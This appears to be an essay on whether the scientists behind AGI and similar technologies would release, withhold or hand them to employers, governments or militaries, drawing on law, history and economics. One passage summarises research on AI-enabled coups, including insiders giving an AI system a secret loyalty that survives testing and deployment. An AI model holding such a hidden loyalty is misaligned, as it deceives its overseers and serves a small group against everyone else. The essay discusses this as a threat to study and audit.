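# Would the scientists who develop a transformative technology hand it to the military, the government or their employers?

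## The choice to publish, withhold or hand over

In December 2015 a group of Silicon Valley investors and engineers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory for artificial intelligence, and promised to give its work away. Sam Altman, one of its two chairmen, told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected the work to surpass human intelligence in time. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, contrasting this with a system that only Google could use. Elon Musk, the other chairman, said that many AIs would probably be better than a few. In his blog essay *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the interview and argued that the promise was dangerous.

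Altman and Musk were settling in advance what the people who create a transformative technology do with it, and whether they get to decide. The same questions came up with several earlier inventions. A transformative technology is one that can change the economy or the balance of military power on a very large scale. The atomic bomb is the standard example, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would be another. The developers are the researchers and engineers who do the work, not the company, university or state that employs them, which may want something different.

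Release means making a result or a working system available to everyone, including rivals and criminals. Withholding means keeping it from outsiders through secrecy, delay or refusal to supply it. Transfer means letting one party, such as an employer or an army, use or control the technology in ways that others cannot.

Publishing is the hardest of these choices to reverse. Some AI companies publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but once they are public, anyone can download the model and retrain it to do what its maker had trained it to refuse, as Alexander (2026) points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

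Real cases often combine these choices. OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers use their models under company rules but keep the weights to themselves. Developers can also attach conditions to a transfer. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) imagines that in 1945 a private company led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer has built the first atomic bombs. President Truman wants to buy two, but Oppenheimer will not let him drop them on cities. Oppenheimer offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any population centre, while the company keeps its own arsenal on which it can disable the switch. Torenberg, who writes for the venture capital firm a16z, had in mind the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of its models.

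### Who gets to choose

An individual researcher can tell a colleague, a newspaper or a foreign embassy what she knows, or keep quiet, and she can resign. Her silence achieves little if six other people know the same thing. A team can agree to withhold a result, but every member has to keep to the agreement, and any one of them can break it by releasing the result to everybody. Each person who joins a project therefore makes the result harder to withhold and easier to release.

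The employer usually owns the results and the equipment, and can publish, sell or shelve the work regardless of what the scientists think. A funder may own nothing but can still have a large say in these decisions by attaching conditions to the next payment. Altman made a similar point when he told Levy that OpenAI, with no shareholders to enrich, could do what its founders believed best for humanity.

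The state can also be a funder or a customer, and unlike any company it can forbid publication or take over the work. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, the state was employer, funder and customer at once. Torenberg remarks that people take the government's control of those bombs so much for granted that it sounds strange to mention it. The bomb's origin in a government programme seems to matter more than he allows. He treats it as circumstantial, but all of Truman's difficulties in Torenberg's story come from changing that one circumstance.

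### Knowledge, artefacts and capacity

A developer's options also depend on whether there is knowledge, an artefact or productive capacity to give. Knowledge is an equation or a method. An artefact is a finished, working thing, such as a bomb or a set of model weights. Productive capacity is the plant that makes such things: a reactor, a uranium enrichment works or a data centre.

Scientists have the most control over the knowledge behind a technology, because it starts with them. A physicist who has worked out how to make a bomb can publish the method or keep it secret, but she still cannot make the bomb. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, retells the early history of nuclear weapons as if it were a story about some future invention. In it, a graduate student can deduce the key insights from published papers, but nobody can build the invention in a bedroom.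 The discussion under the parable lists what the student would lack: large amounts of uranium ore, a "comically" large supply of electricity for one method of purifying it, centrifuges (which give off characteristic vibrations that inspectors can detect), and specialists in shaped explosives.

Whether a scientist could take an artefact from the laboratory depends on the technology. No one at Los Alamos could have carried out a bomb unnoticed, but model weights are a file that an engineer with the right access could in principle copy.

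A researcher who leaves a frontier AI company, one of the firms that train the most capable models, may know how to train the next model. Her employer keeps the capacity to train it, including the data centre and the electricity contract.

Alexander's 2015 essay opens with a story in which these differences disappear. In 1920 some far-sighted people worry that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They worry more when their physicists discover that the bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for a single nation or coalition to corner. They look for a design without uranium and find one that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T engine, although a small mistake in assembly destroys the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household on Earth, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Publishing the design gives every household the weapon because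 each already has the productive capacity or can get it from a scrapyard, whereas readers of a real bomb design would have had no uranium.

Eleven years later, Alexander withdrew part of the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explains that he and others had objected to OpenAI's openness because they did not yet know about compute (the hardware and running time needed to train and operate a model) or how far progress would depend on adding more of it. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that "could simply leak", and that anyone who obtained them could become a leading laboratory. Instead, people who download open weights can use the model but cannot improve on it, which Alexander finds less frightening. He acknowledges that they can still retrain it for hacking.

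### Three answers

One view is that developers will hand the technology over, because they fear that a rival will get it first or because they depend on whoever pays and protects them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects all-out espionage against the companies building AGI once it looks close, and he thinks that a start-up has no hope of defending itself without the government. He therefore expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a national project. In the best-known precedent, Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists took their work on fission to the American government because they feared a German bomb.

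Rivalry may also push developers to publish their work instead of turning to a sponsor. At the end of his 2015 essay, Alexander reported hearing from people in the field that competition was heating up and that careful teams could hardly keep pace with careless ones. He guessed that OpenAI's founders had chosen openness in desperation, perhaps to get ahead with the help of academics and open-source programmers.

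The opposite answer is that developers will keep the technology from governments and employers, either because they no longer need what a sponsor can offer or because their conscience forbids handing it over. Altman gave a mild version of the first reason in 2015, when he said that a laboratory without shareholders could do as it chose. A stronger version would be that nobody can buy the cooperation of someone who controls a machine able to supply nearly everything.

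Torenberg's fictional Oppenheimer is a clear example of the scientist guided by conscience, although Torenberg created him in order to disagree with him. Some people in online AI safety forums sincerely defend this type of scientist. They argue that the researchers who rise to the top of a large laboratory tend to be conscientious as well as clever, and would use what they had built for everyone's good if they could really control it. Opponents reply that this makes the future depend on a lead researcher turning down almost unlimited power. The optimists admit that they rely partly on anecdotal impressions of the people concerned, which is weak evidence when so much is at stake.

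OpenAI's record is a reason not to take early declarations at face value. By 2026 Alexander counted it among the companies that let people use AI only temporarily and on company terms, even though it had just joined Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and more than a hundred others in signing an open letter in favour of open-weights AI.

A third group thinks the decision will not belong to the developers. Aschenbrenner, who also expects a willing transfer, predicts that "one way or another, the USG [US government] will be at the helm". Torenberg thinks the government should be. He argues that if AI is as powerful as its makers believe, anyone who would deny it to the government must justify giving that power to someone else.

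A blunter version of the forecast in the forum debates is that AI researchers will have about as little control over AI as physicists had over the hydrogen bomb, because executives, regulators and politicians will all have some control over it. One reply is that the physicists joined the bomb project voluntarily and knew they would have no say in how the bomb was used. Another participant suspects that many of them cooperated because they believed it would earn them influence later. If so, they did make a choice, but misjudged how much influence it would bring them.

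Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, disputes the forecast on different grounds. He finds it believable, as Aschenbrenner does, that the coming investment will be enough to produce AGI and that military competition between states will depend on it. But he denies that the state must therefore take over the research and the data centres, because a state can control a weapon without owning its whole supply chain. The US Air Force, for example, flies the B-2 bomber, which a private contractor built. On this view, the government would get the finished technology, but much of the knowledge and capacity would stay in private hands.

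The claim that the state will decide also depends on the technology arriving slowly enough for officials to react. Alexander observed in 2015 that governments are suspicious of anybody who becomes strong enough to compete with them, and would probably act against someone a quarter as powerful as themselves. A developer could escape this only if the technology grew strong enough to defeat the US military before the government had time to notice or respond, which Alexander did not rule out.

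A willing transfer and a forced one can look much the same from the outside, since in both the laboratory signs an agreement and the army gets the system. Telling them apart requires asking what would have happened if the developers had refused.

### Replaceability

The answer depends largely on replaceability, which is how quickly and fully someone else can supply what a refuser withholds. A customer turned down by one of a town's forty electricians calls another and loses an hour. But if the only engineer who understands an old power station refuses to repair it, the station may stand idle for months, or a less experienced engineer may get it running at half its output.

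*Should AI Be Open?* describes a race to build AI whose outcome may depend on whether the developers publish their plans. Dr. Good will test his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he wins any fair race because he skips the years of testing. Dr. Good's restraint therefore achieves little if Dr. Amoral can find equally able staff. Scott Alexander had hoped that all the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, and that Dr. Amoral could not replace them. But if Dr. Good publishes his plans, Dr. Amoral can use them and no longer needs those researchers.

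Alexander estimates that the best closed AI models in 2026 are about six months ahead of the best open-weights model, a gap that has held for several years. A customer turned away by every company with closed models would therefore wait about half a year for a free substitute, but if only one company refused him, he could probably go to a competitor the same week.

Supporters of open weights conclude from facts like this that a ban would be pointless, since bad people will get the models anyway. A researcher whose employer asks her to work on a weapon can similarly reason that someone else will do it if she does not. But a refusal that only delays the work may still be worth making. Alexander thinks a six-month lead would give whoever holds it time to warn others and prepare defences, provided the leading models are themselves safe.

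The value of withholding a discovery depends on how long it delays others, which people at the time may misjudge. In Gwern's retelling of the nuclear case, American experts believed Soviet scientists would need another decade or longer to copy the bomb, but the Soviets took half the projected time.

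## Whether a team could keep the technology from its employer

A researcher who wants to keep a result from the outside world usually needs her employer's consent. Keeping it from the employer is much harder, because in most laboratories the employer owns in advance whatever its researchers find.

### What the employer owns

Under American patent law, an invention belongs to the person who made it until a contract transfers it to a company. Technology firms routinely have new staff sign a clause assigning the firm whatever they invent in the job. The exact wording can decide who owns an invention. Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford University, had agreed to assign his future inventions to the university. While learning a technique at the biotechnology company Cetus, he signed a second agreement, saying that he did "hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he devised there. Stanford later sued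 Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business, over a method of measuring HIV in the blood, and lost. The appeal court treated the first agreement as a promise to transfer future inventions and the second as a transfer that took effect as soon as the invention existed. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected Stanford's argument that its federal funding gave it a better claim. A team whose contracts use the second wording never owns what it invents for the company, so it never has a legal right to keep it.

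When no contract settles who owns an invention, American courts look at what the employee was hired to do. In the 1920s, Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell worked on radio at the government's Bureau of Standards and found a way to run radio sets from household current, which was not their assigned task. The government sued for the patents. In 1933 the Supreme Court let the inventors keep them, but the government had a "shop right" to use the invention without paying. So a team could win the patents in court and still be unable to keep the technology from its employer.

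In California, an assignment clause cannot give an employer an invention that an employee made entirely on her own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets. This protection does not cover inventions related to the employer's business or to research that the employer is doing or plainly about to do. A programmer at a shipping firm could therefore probably keep an AI training method she worked out at home in her own time, but a researcher at OpenAI probably could not. Copyright law treats the employer as the author of any code that staff write as part of the job.

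Trade-secret law covers most of what remains, including model weights, training data and notes on which experiments failed. Information is a company's trade secret if it is valuable because competitors lack it and the company takes reasonable measures to keep it from them. Someone who steals a trade secret can face prison as well as a lawsuit. US law exempts a researcher who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this exemption would be little use to a team that also wanted to keep the technology from the government.

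A team that controlled the machines might ignore all of this, but at an AI company the employer controls them. The models are in data centres that the company owns or rents, and staff reach them through accounts that it can close in minutes. A researcher who leaves has to find other machines, and her former colleagues may overtake her before she does.

### Leaving with what one knows

Researchers can leave, though, and in California they can go to a direct competitor. State law voids non-compete clauses, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered clauses signed in other states. California's courts also reject the theory, accepted by some other American courts, that an engineer can be kept out of a new job because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there. In 2018 a California appeal court struck down a clause against recruiting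 former colleagues, so a whole team may be able to leave together, though its members would lose their unvested shares.

An employee who leaves may take her skill, her general experience and anything already public. She may not take files, code or weights, or rebuild from memory a specific method the company has kept secret. The boundary is hard to draw in AI research. Someone who has spent three years watching large training runs fail has learned which ideas to avoid, and a court could treat that knowledge as either her own experience or her employer's secret.

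Many AI researchers have left their employers anyway. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Akshita Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 "neolabs", independent laboratories that researchers founded over a two-year period, often after leaving large technology companies. They raised $23 billion in total, although fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months. Its reported total later reached $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab.

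These firms are the best evidence that researchers can get away from an employer, but they also show how much money it takes. The average neolab has raised nearly $800 million, though a few large ones pull that figure up, and a laboratory without a product depends on its investors for the next round. Founders can keep a majority of the votes, but they still need someone to pay next year's computing bill. The old employer loses only people, and it keeps its models and can hire replacements.

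### An engineer who took the files

Linwei Ding took confidential documents from Google that a departing engineer is not allowed to take. He joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to documents about the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal account on Google's own cloud service between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine.

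During those months Ding was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the indictment, in which a Zhisuan document mentions Google's computing platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be in the office.

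Google's access controls failed to stop Ding for about a year. At trial, his lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material, according to *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Infobae, 2026). Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so this argument might have led the jury to doubt that the documents were secrets at all. The jury rejected it and in January 2026 convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

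Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, seven months after the verdict. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Twelve days later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint.

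He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The recommended range was zero to six months, and the statutory maximum was ten years on each count. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

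A year in prison would hardly deter someone who believed that the balance of world power depended on a file. The larger obstacle for Ding was that he lacked the money and the very large number of chips he would have needed to build a supercomputer. He had documents about one, and he told potential investors, whose money he needed, that he could build it.

Google still had the originals. A thief who copies a design can give it to a third party, but the owner still has it. A team that wanted to keep a technology from its employer would have to destroy its work or conceal that it had succeeded.

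### Hiding the achievement

*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), an essay generally credited to Michael Vassar, contains an unusually detailed plan for concealment. Its subject is molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building products from individual molecules with atomic precision. The central device is the nanofactory, a machine that could make most durable goods very cheaply and could also make more nanofactories. Vassar supposes that a private company builds the first one within twenty years, and that competitors need a few more years to catch up. (The twenty years ran out in May 2026 without a nanofactory.)

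The company begins by pretending that it has not yet built a nanofactory, and continues to spend heavily and publicly on nanofactory research long after the first one works. It sells what look like modest by-products of that research, such as better diamonds, cheap carbon nanotubes and computers slightly more powerful than others at the same price. The apparent expense of the research discourages imitators, and the programme hires many of the experts who could have helped them. A patent on the nanofactory itself would show pirates how to build one, so the company instead patents components and broad ideas that get in competitors' way.

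The company Vassar describes raises money by borrowing rather than selling shares, because shareholders might demand quick profits and could take control away from the people with the long-term plan. Lenders want only repayment, and Vassar expects the company to grow so fast that "even ludicrous debts" from a few years earlier become trivial. The creditors would also have an interest in the company's survival, which he counts as political protection.

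Vassar also describes how the company could guard against theft and coercion. No individual in the company knows all or nearly all of what is needed to build a nanofactory, so a government that interrogates one of them learns too little to build one. The machines are too big to carry off unnoticed, and each contains a mechanism that can destroy it. To deter seizure, the company puts some plants in countries with little respect for private property and waits for one of those governments to take a plant. It then destroys the stolen machines and refuses to trade with that country, which warns other states against doing the same. Vassar thinks it would be unwise to threaten the United States directly. He would rather play down what the technology can do, partly to reduce the pressure to share it with armed forces he does not trust.

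The plan is ingenious, but it lets the company's leaders keep the technology from states, shareholders and competitors without giving anyone a way to keep it from those leaders. Splitting the knowledge makes the researchers weaker still, because whoever puts the parts together decides who gets the technology. A researcher who understands an eighth of a nanofactory cannot sell the design to a foreign power, but she also cannot withhold it from her managers, and she may not even know that hers was the last missing part.

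The deception also works only if most people think nanofactories are impossible. Vassar expected conditions like those of early aviation, when scattered inventors worked on something experts had dismissed. He concedes that secrecy would have little point if nanotechnology were "the 21st century's space race". AI in 2026 looks much more like the space race, with 29 new laboratories in two years and investors who closely follow rumours about the old ones.

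He does not mention that a company borrowing to invent a machine it already has is deceiving its lenders about what they are funding. Any accountant who notices has good reason to report it, and a prosecutor has reason to take the report seriously.

### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark tells a similar story about AI at the start of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), in a passage that the magazine Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus and focused on making it good at one task, programming other AI systems. Their colleagues think they are likeable dreamers who are decades from success. One Friday morning, while their families think they are on a corporate retreat, the Omegas let Prometheus start redesigning itself.

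By that night the software can earn money on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. The Omegas have already opened thousands of accounts under invented names. They rent computers from Amazon to run the software and take in more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. They stop at about a million dollars a day because more would attract attention. With this income, they don't have to make awkward requests to the chief financial officer for money.

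Next the Omegas start a media company and sell animated series that Prometheus makes. They claim that the series come from independent producers in remote places. Within three months the company takes in over $100 million a day. Some people suspect that a powerful AI is behind it, so the Omegas pay for a disinformation campaign. They build data centres through shell companies, whose staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud business. They also hire scientists at several sites and give them research reports that Prometheus wrote, but the scientists believe the reports came from colleagues elsewhere.

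The Omegas hide their work from the finance chief, from Amazon, and from governments that they think would kidnap people to get the code. Their chief executive knows about it, since he picked each of them and had always dreamed of general AI. Tegmark therefore describes a chief executive who, with the help of a loyal team, keeps a technology from his own company and its owners. A team that also had to deceive the chief executive would lack his protection and his budget.

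### How long the secret would last

Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a one per cent chance of giving it away in any year, whether through conscience, carelessness or a bribe, and that these chances are independent. The probability that *n* people all keep it for a year is then 0.99 to the power *n*. For ten people that is about 90 per cent, for a hundred it is 37 per cent, and for a thousand it is less than one in twenty thousand. The one per cent figure is invented, and handpicked idealists might do better. Colleagues also influence one another, so their chances are not independent. But doubling the number of people lowers the probability of keeping the secret roughly as much as doubling each person's chance of talking, and a growing project can hardly avoid hiring.

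The Omegas all know the plan, but they are a small team, whereas Vassar's company employs thousands of researchers. He considers recruiting them safely a difficult but manageable problem, because many companies already face a similar one. But he also thinks the largest risks are internal, because some of those researchers might try to develop a dangerous AI on the company's computers.

Tegmark solves the money problem with compound growth. If the money doubles every eight hours, a thousand dollars grows to more than a million in 80 hours. That works only if nobody else is selling the same service. A real laboratory a few months ahead of its rivals would enter a market where the rivals' models already do such tasks cheaply, so its profit would be much smaller.

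A company has to pay to train a model before the model can earn anything, so the finance department, the data-centre staff and the electricity supplier all know that something large is running, though they may not know how well the model works. A small group that saw the results first could perhaps keep them secret for some weeks, but other employees constantly test and use new models, and somebody would notice.

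The group might try to copy the weights and leave. It could rent enough computing power to run the model, at least on a small scale, but the employer would still have a copy and the means to train a successor. The stolen model would probably be out of date within a year.

### If AI replaces the accomplices

Most of these obstacles exist because a secret project needs people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Anyone who wants to seize power today must win over soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. If AI could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only him.

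They describe two further dangers. Insiders could make an AI system secretly loyal to themselves, and it would stay loyal after others had tested it and put it to use, perhaps in the armed forces. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves while everyone else worked with weaker ones.

Davidson and his colleagues worry mainly about heads of AI companies, political leaders and senior officials. Ordinary researchers have less opportunity, because they do not control what the company deploys or who gets access. This fits Tegmark's story, in which the chief executive is one of the conspirators. It also suggests that the researchers' position will get worse as AI takes over their work. A chief executive who needs fewer of them has fewer people to persuade, and loses less if they object.

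The paper recommends that AI companies make and enforce rules against such misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several parties so that no small group has a monopoly. It also recommends that governments supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would obstruct a well-meaning team as much as a malicious one. An auditor searching for a hidden loyalty to the chief executive could also find one to the researchers' idea of what is good for humanity. The whole argument concerns AI that can replace people in nearly every role that matters, so it is a forecast that nobody can test directly yet.

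### Inventors who owned their work

Wilbur and Orville Wright had no employer. They paid for their flying experiments with money from their bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, and one mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built their engine. They first flew in December 1903, and by October 1905 Wilbur could stay in the air for 39 minutes. They owned the knowledge and the aeroplane, and they could build more in their own workshop. If owning a technology were enough for scientists to keep it from the military, the Wrights could have done so.

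Instead, the Wright brothers offered their aeroplane to the US government in January 1905, through their congressman. They proposed either to build machines to an agreed specification or to hand over everything they had learned, with a licence to use their patents. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification had recently lost $50,000 on an aeroplane by the scientist Samuel Langley, which fell into the Potomac. The board treated the brothers' offer as a request for a grant and told them to come back when they had a practical machine. They wrote again that October, and the board turned them away.

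The Wright brothers withheld the aeroplane for a time as a bargaining tactic. They did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908, and they refused to show the machine to any buyer who had not signed a contract, because an engineer who saw it might copy it. They also offered it to the British and French governments. The US Army asked for bids in December 1907 and signed a $25,000 contract with them in February 1908. That September, a crash during the trials killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge and badly injured Orville. The army accepted a new machine in August 1909 and paid $30,000, including a bonus for speed.

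Vassar was right that disbelief can hide an invention. In 1904 and 1905 the Wrights flew in a pasture beside an electric railway, in view of the passengers, and most newspapers ignored them. But the brothers used their head start to look for a military customer, and they seem to have had no moral qualms about it. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. Refusing to sell would not have kept aircraft from armies for long. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in the autumn of 1906, and Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit there in January 1908, a month before the Wrights signed their contract.

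## Whether abundance weakens the pull of money

The Wright brothers held the aeroplane back to protect its price, and the US Army got it by paying. The brothers would sell for money because the aeroplane did not make money less useful to them, but some transformative technologies might make money less useful to their sellers.

Employers get researchers to deliver their work largely by paying them. Researchers who built a machine that could supply food, houses and medicine at almost no cost would have less reason to hand it over for pay, because once it worked they could have most of what a salary buys without the salary. This argument assumes abundance, a condition in which most goods cost so little that ordinary income no longer limits what people can have.

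### Where the idea comes from

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would have a standard of living four to eight times higher and might work only fifteen hours a week. He also expected them to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen by roughly as much as he predicted, but most workers there still have full-time jobs, including many who could afford not to. Keynes had allowed for this possibility, since he thought people could satisfy the needs they feel whatever their neighbours have, but that their wish to be above their neighbours might have no limit.

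Sam Altman applied a similar forecast to AI in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He expected AI to do most work and make most goods far cheaper. He proposed a fund for all adult Americans, into which large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. He therefore expected shares and land to stay valuable even as goods became cheap.

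OpenAI raised a more radical doubt in a warning to investors on its website. heise online's *Investments are donations* described the warning in 2024, when the company was already discussing a change of structure. OpenAI said that investors could lose everything and would be wise to think of their money as a donation, because it might be hard to tell "what role money will play" once AGI exists. This is weaker than a prediction that money will lose its value. OpenAI also said that it might never make a profit and that its mission came first, so the warning probably also served to protect the company from disappointed investors.

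The structure behind the warning capped what investors and staff could earn. When OpenAI set up the cap in 2019, it wrote that success would create vastly more value than it owed them, and that the excess would belong to its non-profit parent. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi quotes Altman as saying that a company with AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this would be too much for one group of investors. This case for the cap fits badly with the warning, because a cap on profits matters only if profits will still buy something.

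OpenAI's public page no longer carried the warning after the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* now says that all shareholders own the same traditional stock, which gains value as the company does. In a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, Altman had argued that the profit cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not when there were many. Investors cared about the change, and SoftBank did not treat its money as a donation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investor could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured.

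### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which kinds of payment abundance would weaken. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, and the natural logarithm is a convenient way to express this. If a researcher has wealth *b* and someone offers her a payment *w*, her gain is

gain = ln((*b* + *w*)/*b*).

In a hypothetical example, a scientist starts with $5 million, and abundance later gives her a standard of living that would cost $500 million today.

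| Payment | Wealth without it | Size of payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, before abundance | $5m | $10m | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| The same cash, after abundance | $500m | $10m | ln 1.02 = 0.02 |
| Shares that have grown a hundredfold | $500m | $1,000m | ln 3 = 1.10 |

After abundance, cash loses nearly all its pull on a scientist, but her shares keep theirs because they have grown as fast as everything else she has. An employer could therefore still use shares to keep her.

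The result for cash depends on how abundance comes about. The table assumes that she gets free goods, or that her existing property grows, while prices stay the same. If prices instead fell to a hundredth of today's level, her $10 million would buy a hundred times as much, and its pull would be 1.10 again.

The result for shares assumes logarithmic utility, which means that tripling a fortune is worth as much to a billionaire as to a shopkeeper. Some people's interest in money falls faster than that as they get richer. If the researcher's utility were minus one divided by her wealth, another formula that economists use, the gain from the shares after abundance would be only a hundredth of the gain from the cash before it, and she would be hard to win over with either cash or shares.

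She also has to decide before she knows whether abundance is coming. If she thinks there is an even chance that it will arrive before she spends the money, the money is worth the average of 1.10 and 0.02, or 0.56. So it keeps about half its ordinary pull even for someone who takes the prospect of abundance much more seriously than most people do.

Employers can also pay scientists before abundance arrives. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who accepted could buy a house that summer, whatever effect AGI later had on the value of money.

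### Goods in fixed supply

Economic growth cannot increase the supply of land in the middle of San Francisco, even if a machine can build houses for nothing. Rank and political influence are also in fixed supply. If everyone became a hundred times richer, people who wanted the same hillside would bid up its price. A fixed sum of cash would then be of little help in buying it, but shares that had grown with the economy would help.

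San Francisco already has a small version of the auction. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate by the property firm Redfin that Anthropic's current and former staff could afford 9 per cent of all homes in the city after the company's share sale in November 2026. The typical home there sold for $1.7 million in October, nearly 19 per cent more than a year earlier.

Employers and governments can also offer rank and influence directly. A company can make a researcher its chief scientist, and a government can give her a say in how it uses what she built. Abundance would not make these offers less attractive and might make them more so, since people with every ordinary comfort would have little else to compete for.

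### The factory that cannot copy itself

Whoever owns the machine can also prevent abundance, or at least charge for it. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2006) imagines a ten-kilogram household appliance that turns piped gas into a kilogram of goods an hour. Running half the time for ten years, it would make about 44,000 kilograms, enough for a household's food and other everyday goods, with plenty left for furniture and cars.

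Freitas supposes that the manufacturer charges $4,400 for a nanofactory that may cost it only $10 to make. It can charge this much because the machine will not make another nanofactory. If it did, the first customer could supply all the others. He considers it unreasonable to expect manufacturers to pay for developing a self-copying machine and then sell it without restrictions, because it would destroy their own market and threaten every other manufacturer's. He compares this with farming, where crops copy themselves and the big seed companies survive partly by selling farmers new seed each season. Governments would have their own reasons to cooperate in restricting the machines, since an unrestricted nanofactory could make weapons.

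Even if materials and energy cost nothing, Freitas estimates that goods from a nanofactory would cost at least 30 cents a kilogram. Ten cents would pay for the machine, and the rest would go on licences, taxes, insurance and similar charges. Most people would still call that abundance, but the manufacturer and the state would set the terms. He also mentions that the maker could give nanofactories away and charge for the designs. AI companies that sell access to a model but keep the weights have a similar business.

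The restriction lasts only as long as every maker keeps to it. One unrestricted machine, whether stolen or released on principle, could copy itself until everybody had one. Until then, researchers depend on their employer for the benefits of what they made, just as customers do. The abundance argument therefore applies mainly to people who control the machine, and researchers at a large company rarely do.

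### Whether capital would matter more

L Rudolf L, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* (2024) that AGI will make money more powerful. Today, a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people, who are hard to recognise and often care about things other than pay. If AI can do the work, he can rent more machines instead. Meanwhile, people without capital lose the main thing they have to sell, their labour. Those who are rich when AGI arrives would stay rich, and hardly anyone else could catch up.

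The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that in the past machines needed people to run them, so more machines made workers more valuable, and wages rose along with profits. Robots and AI that could fully replace workers would break this link. Nearly all income would go to owners, and the people who started with the most and saved the most would pull further ahead. Trammell and Patel recommend heavy taxes on capital, which would need international agreement because capital can move between countries.

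A researcher who believed this would want money before AGI more than ever, because she might have only a few years in which she could still use her skills to become one of the owners. An employer who pays in shares would therefore have more influence over her, whereas the abundance argument implies it would have less.

Both essays depend on property staying secure, and critics doubt that it would. The French nobility owned a great deal in 1788 and then lost their estates. States protect property partly because they need the people who own it and work on it, and an owner whom AI had made economically useless would have little to bargain with. She might not even be able to prove what she owned if forged records became convincing enough. Defenders of the capital view reply that the nobles lost their estates in a violent revolution, and that companies are working hard to keep AI under their owners'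 control. Such control would help the largest owners more than an engineer with a small holding.

If shares might not survive, a developer has reason to prefer control of the technology itself. But the government is the most likely protector of her shares, so she also has reason to stay on good terms with it. I expect most people whose fortunes are in shares to side with the government, since few of them could seize a data centre.

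### Promising the profits in advance

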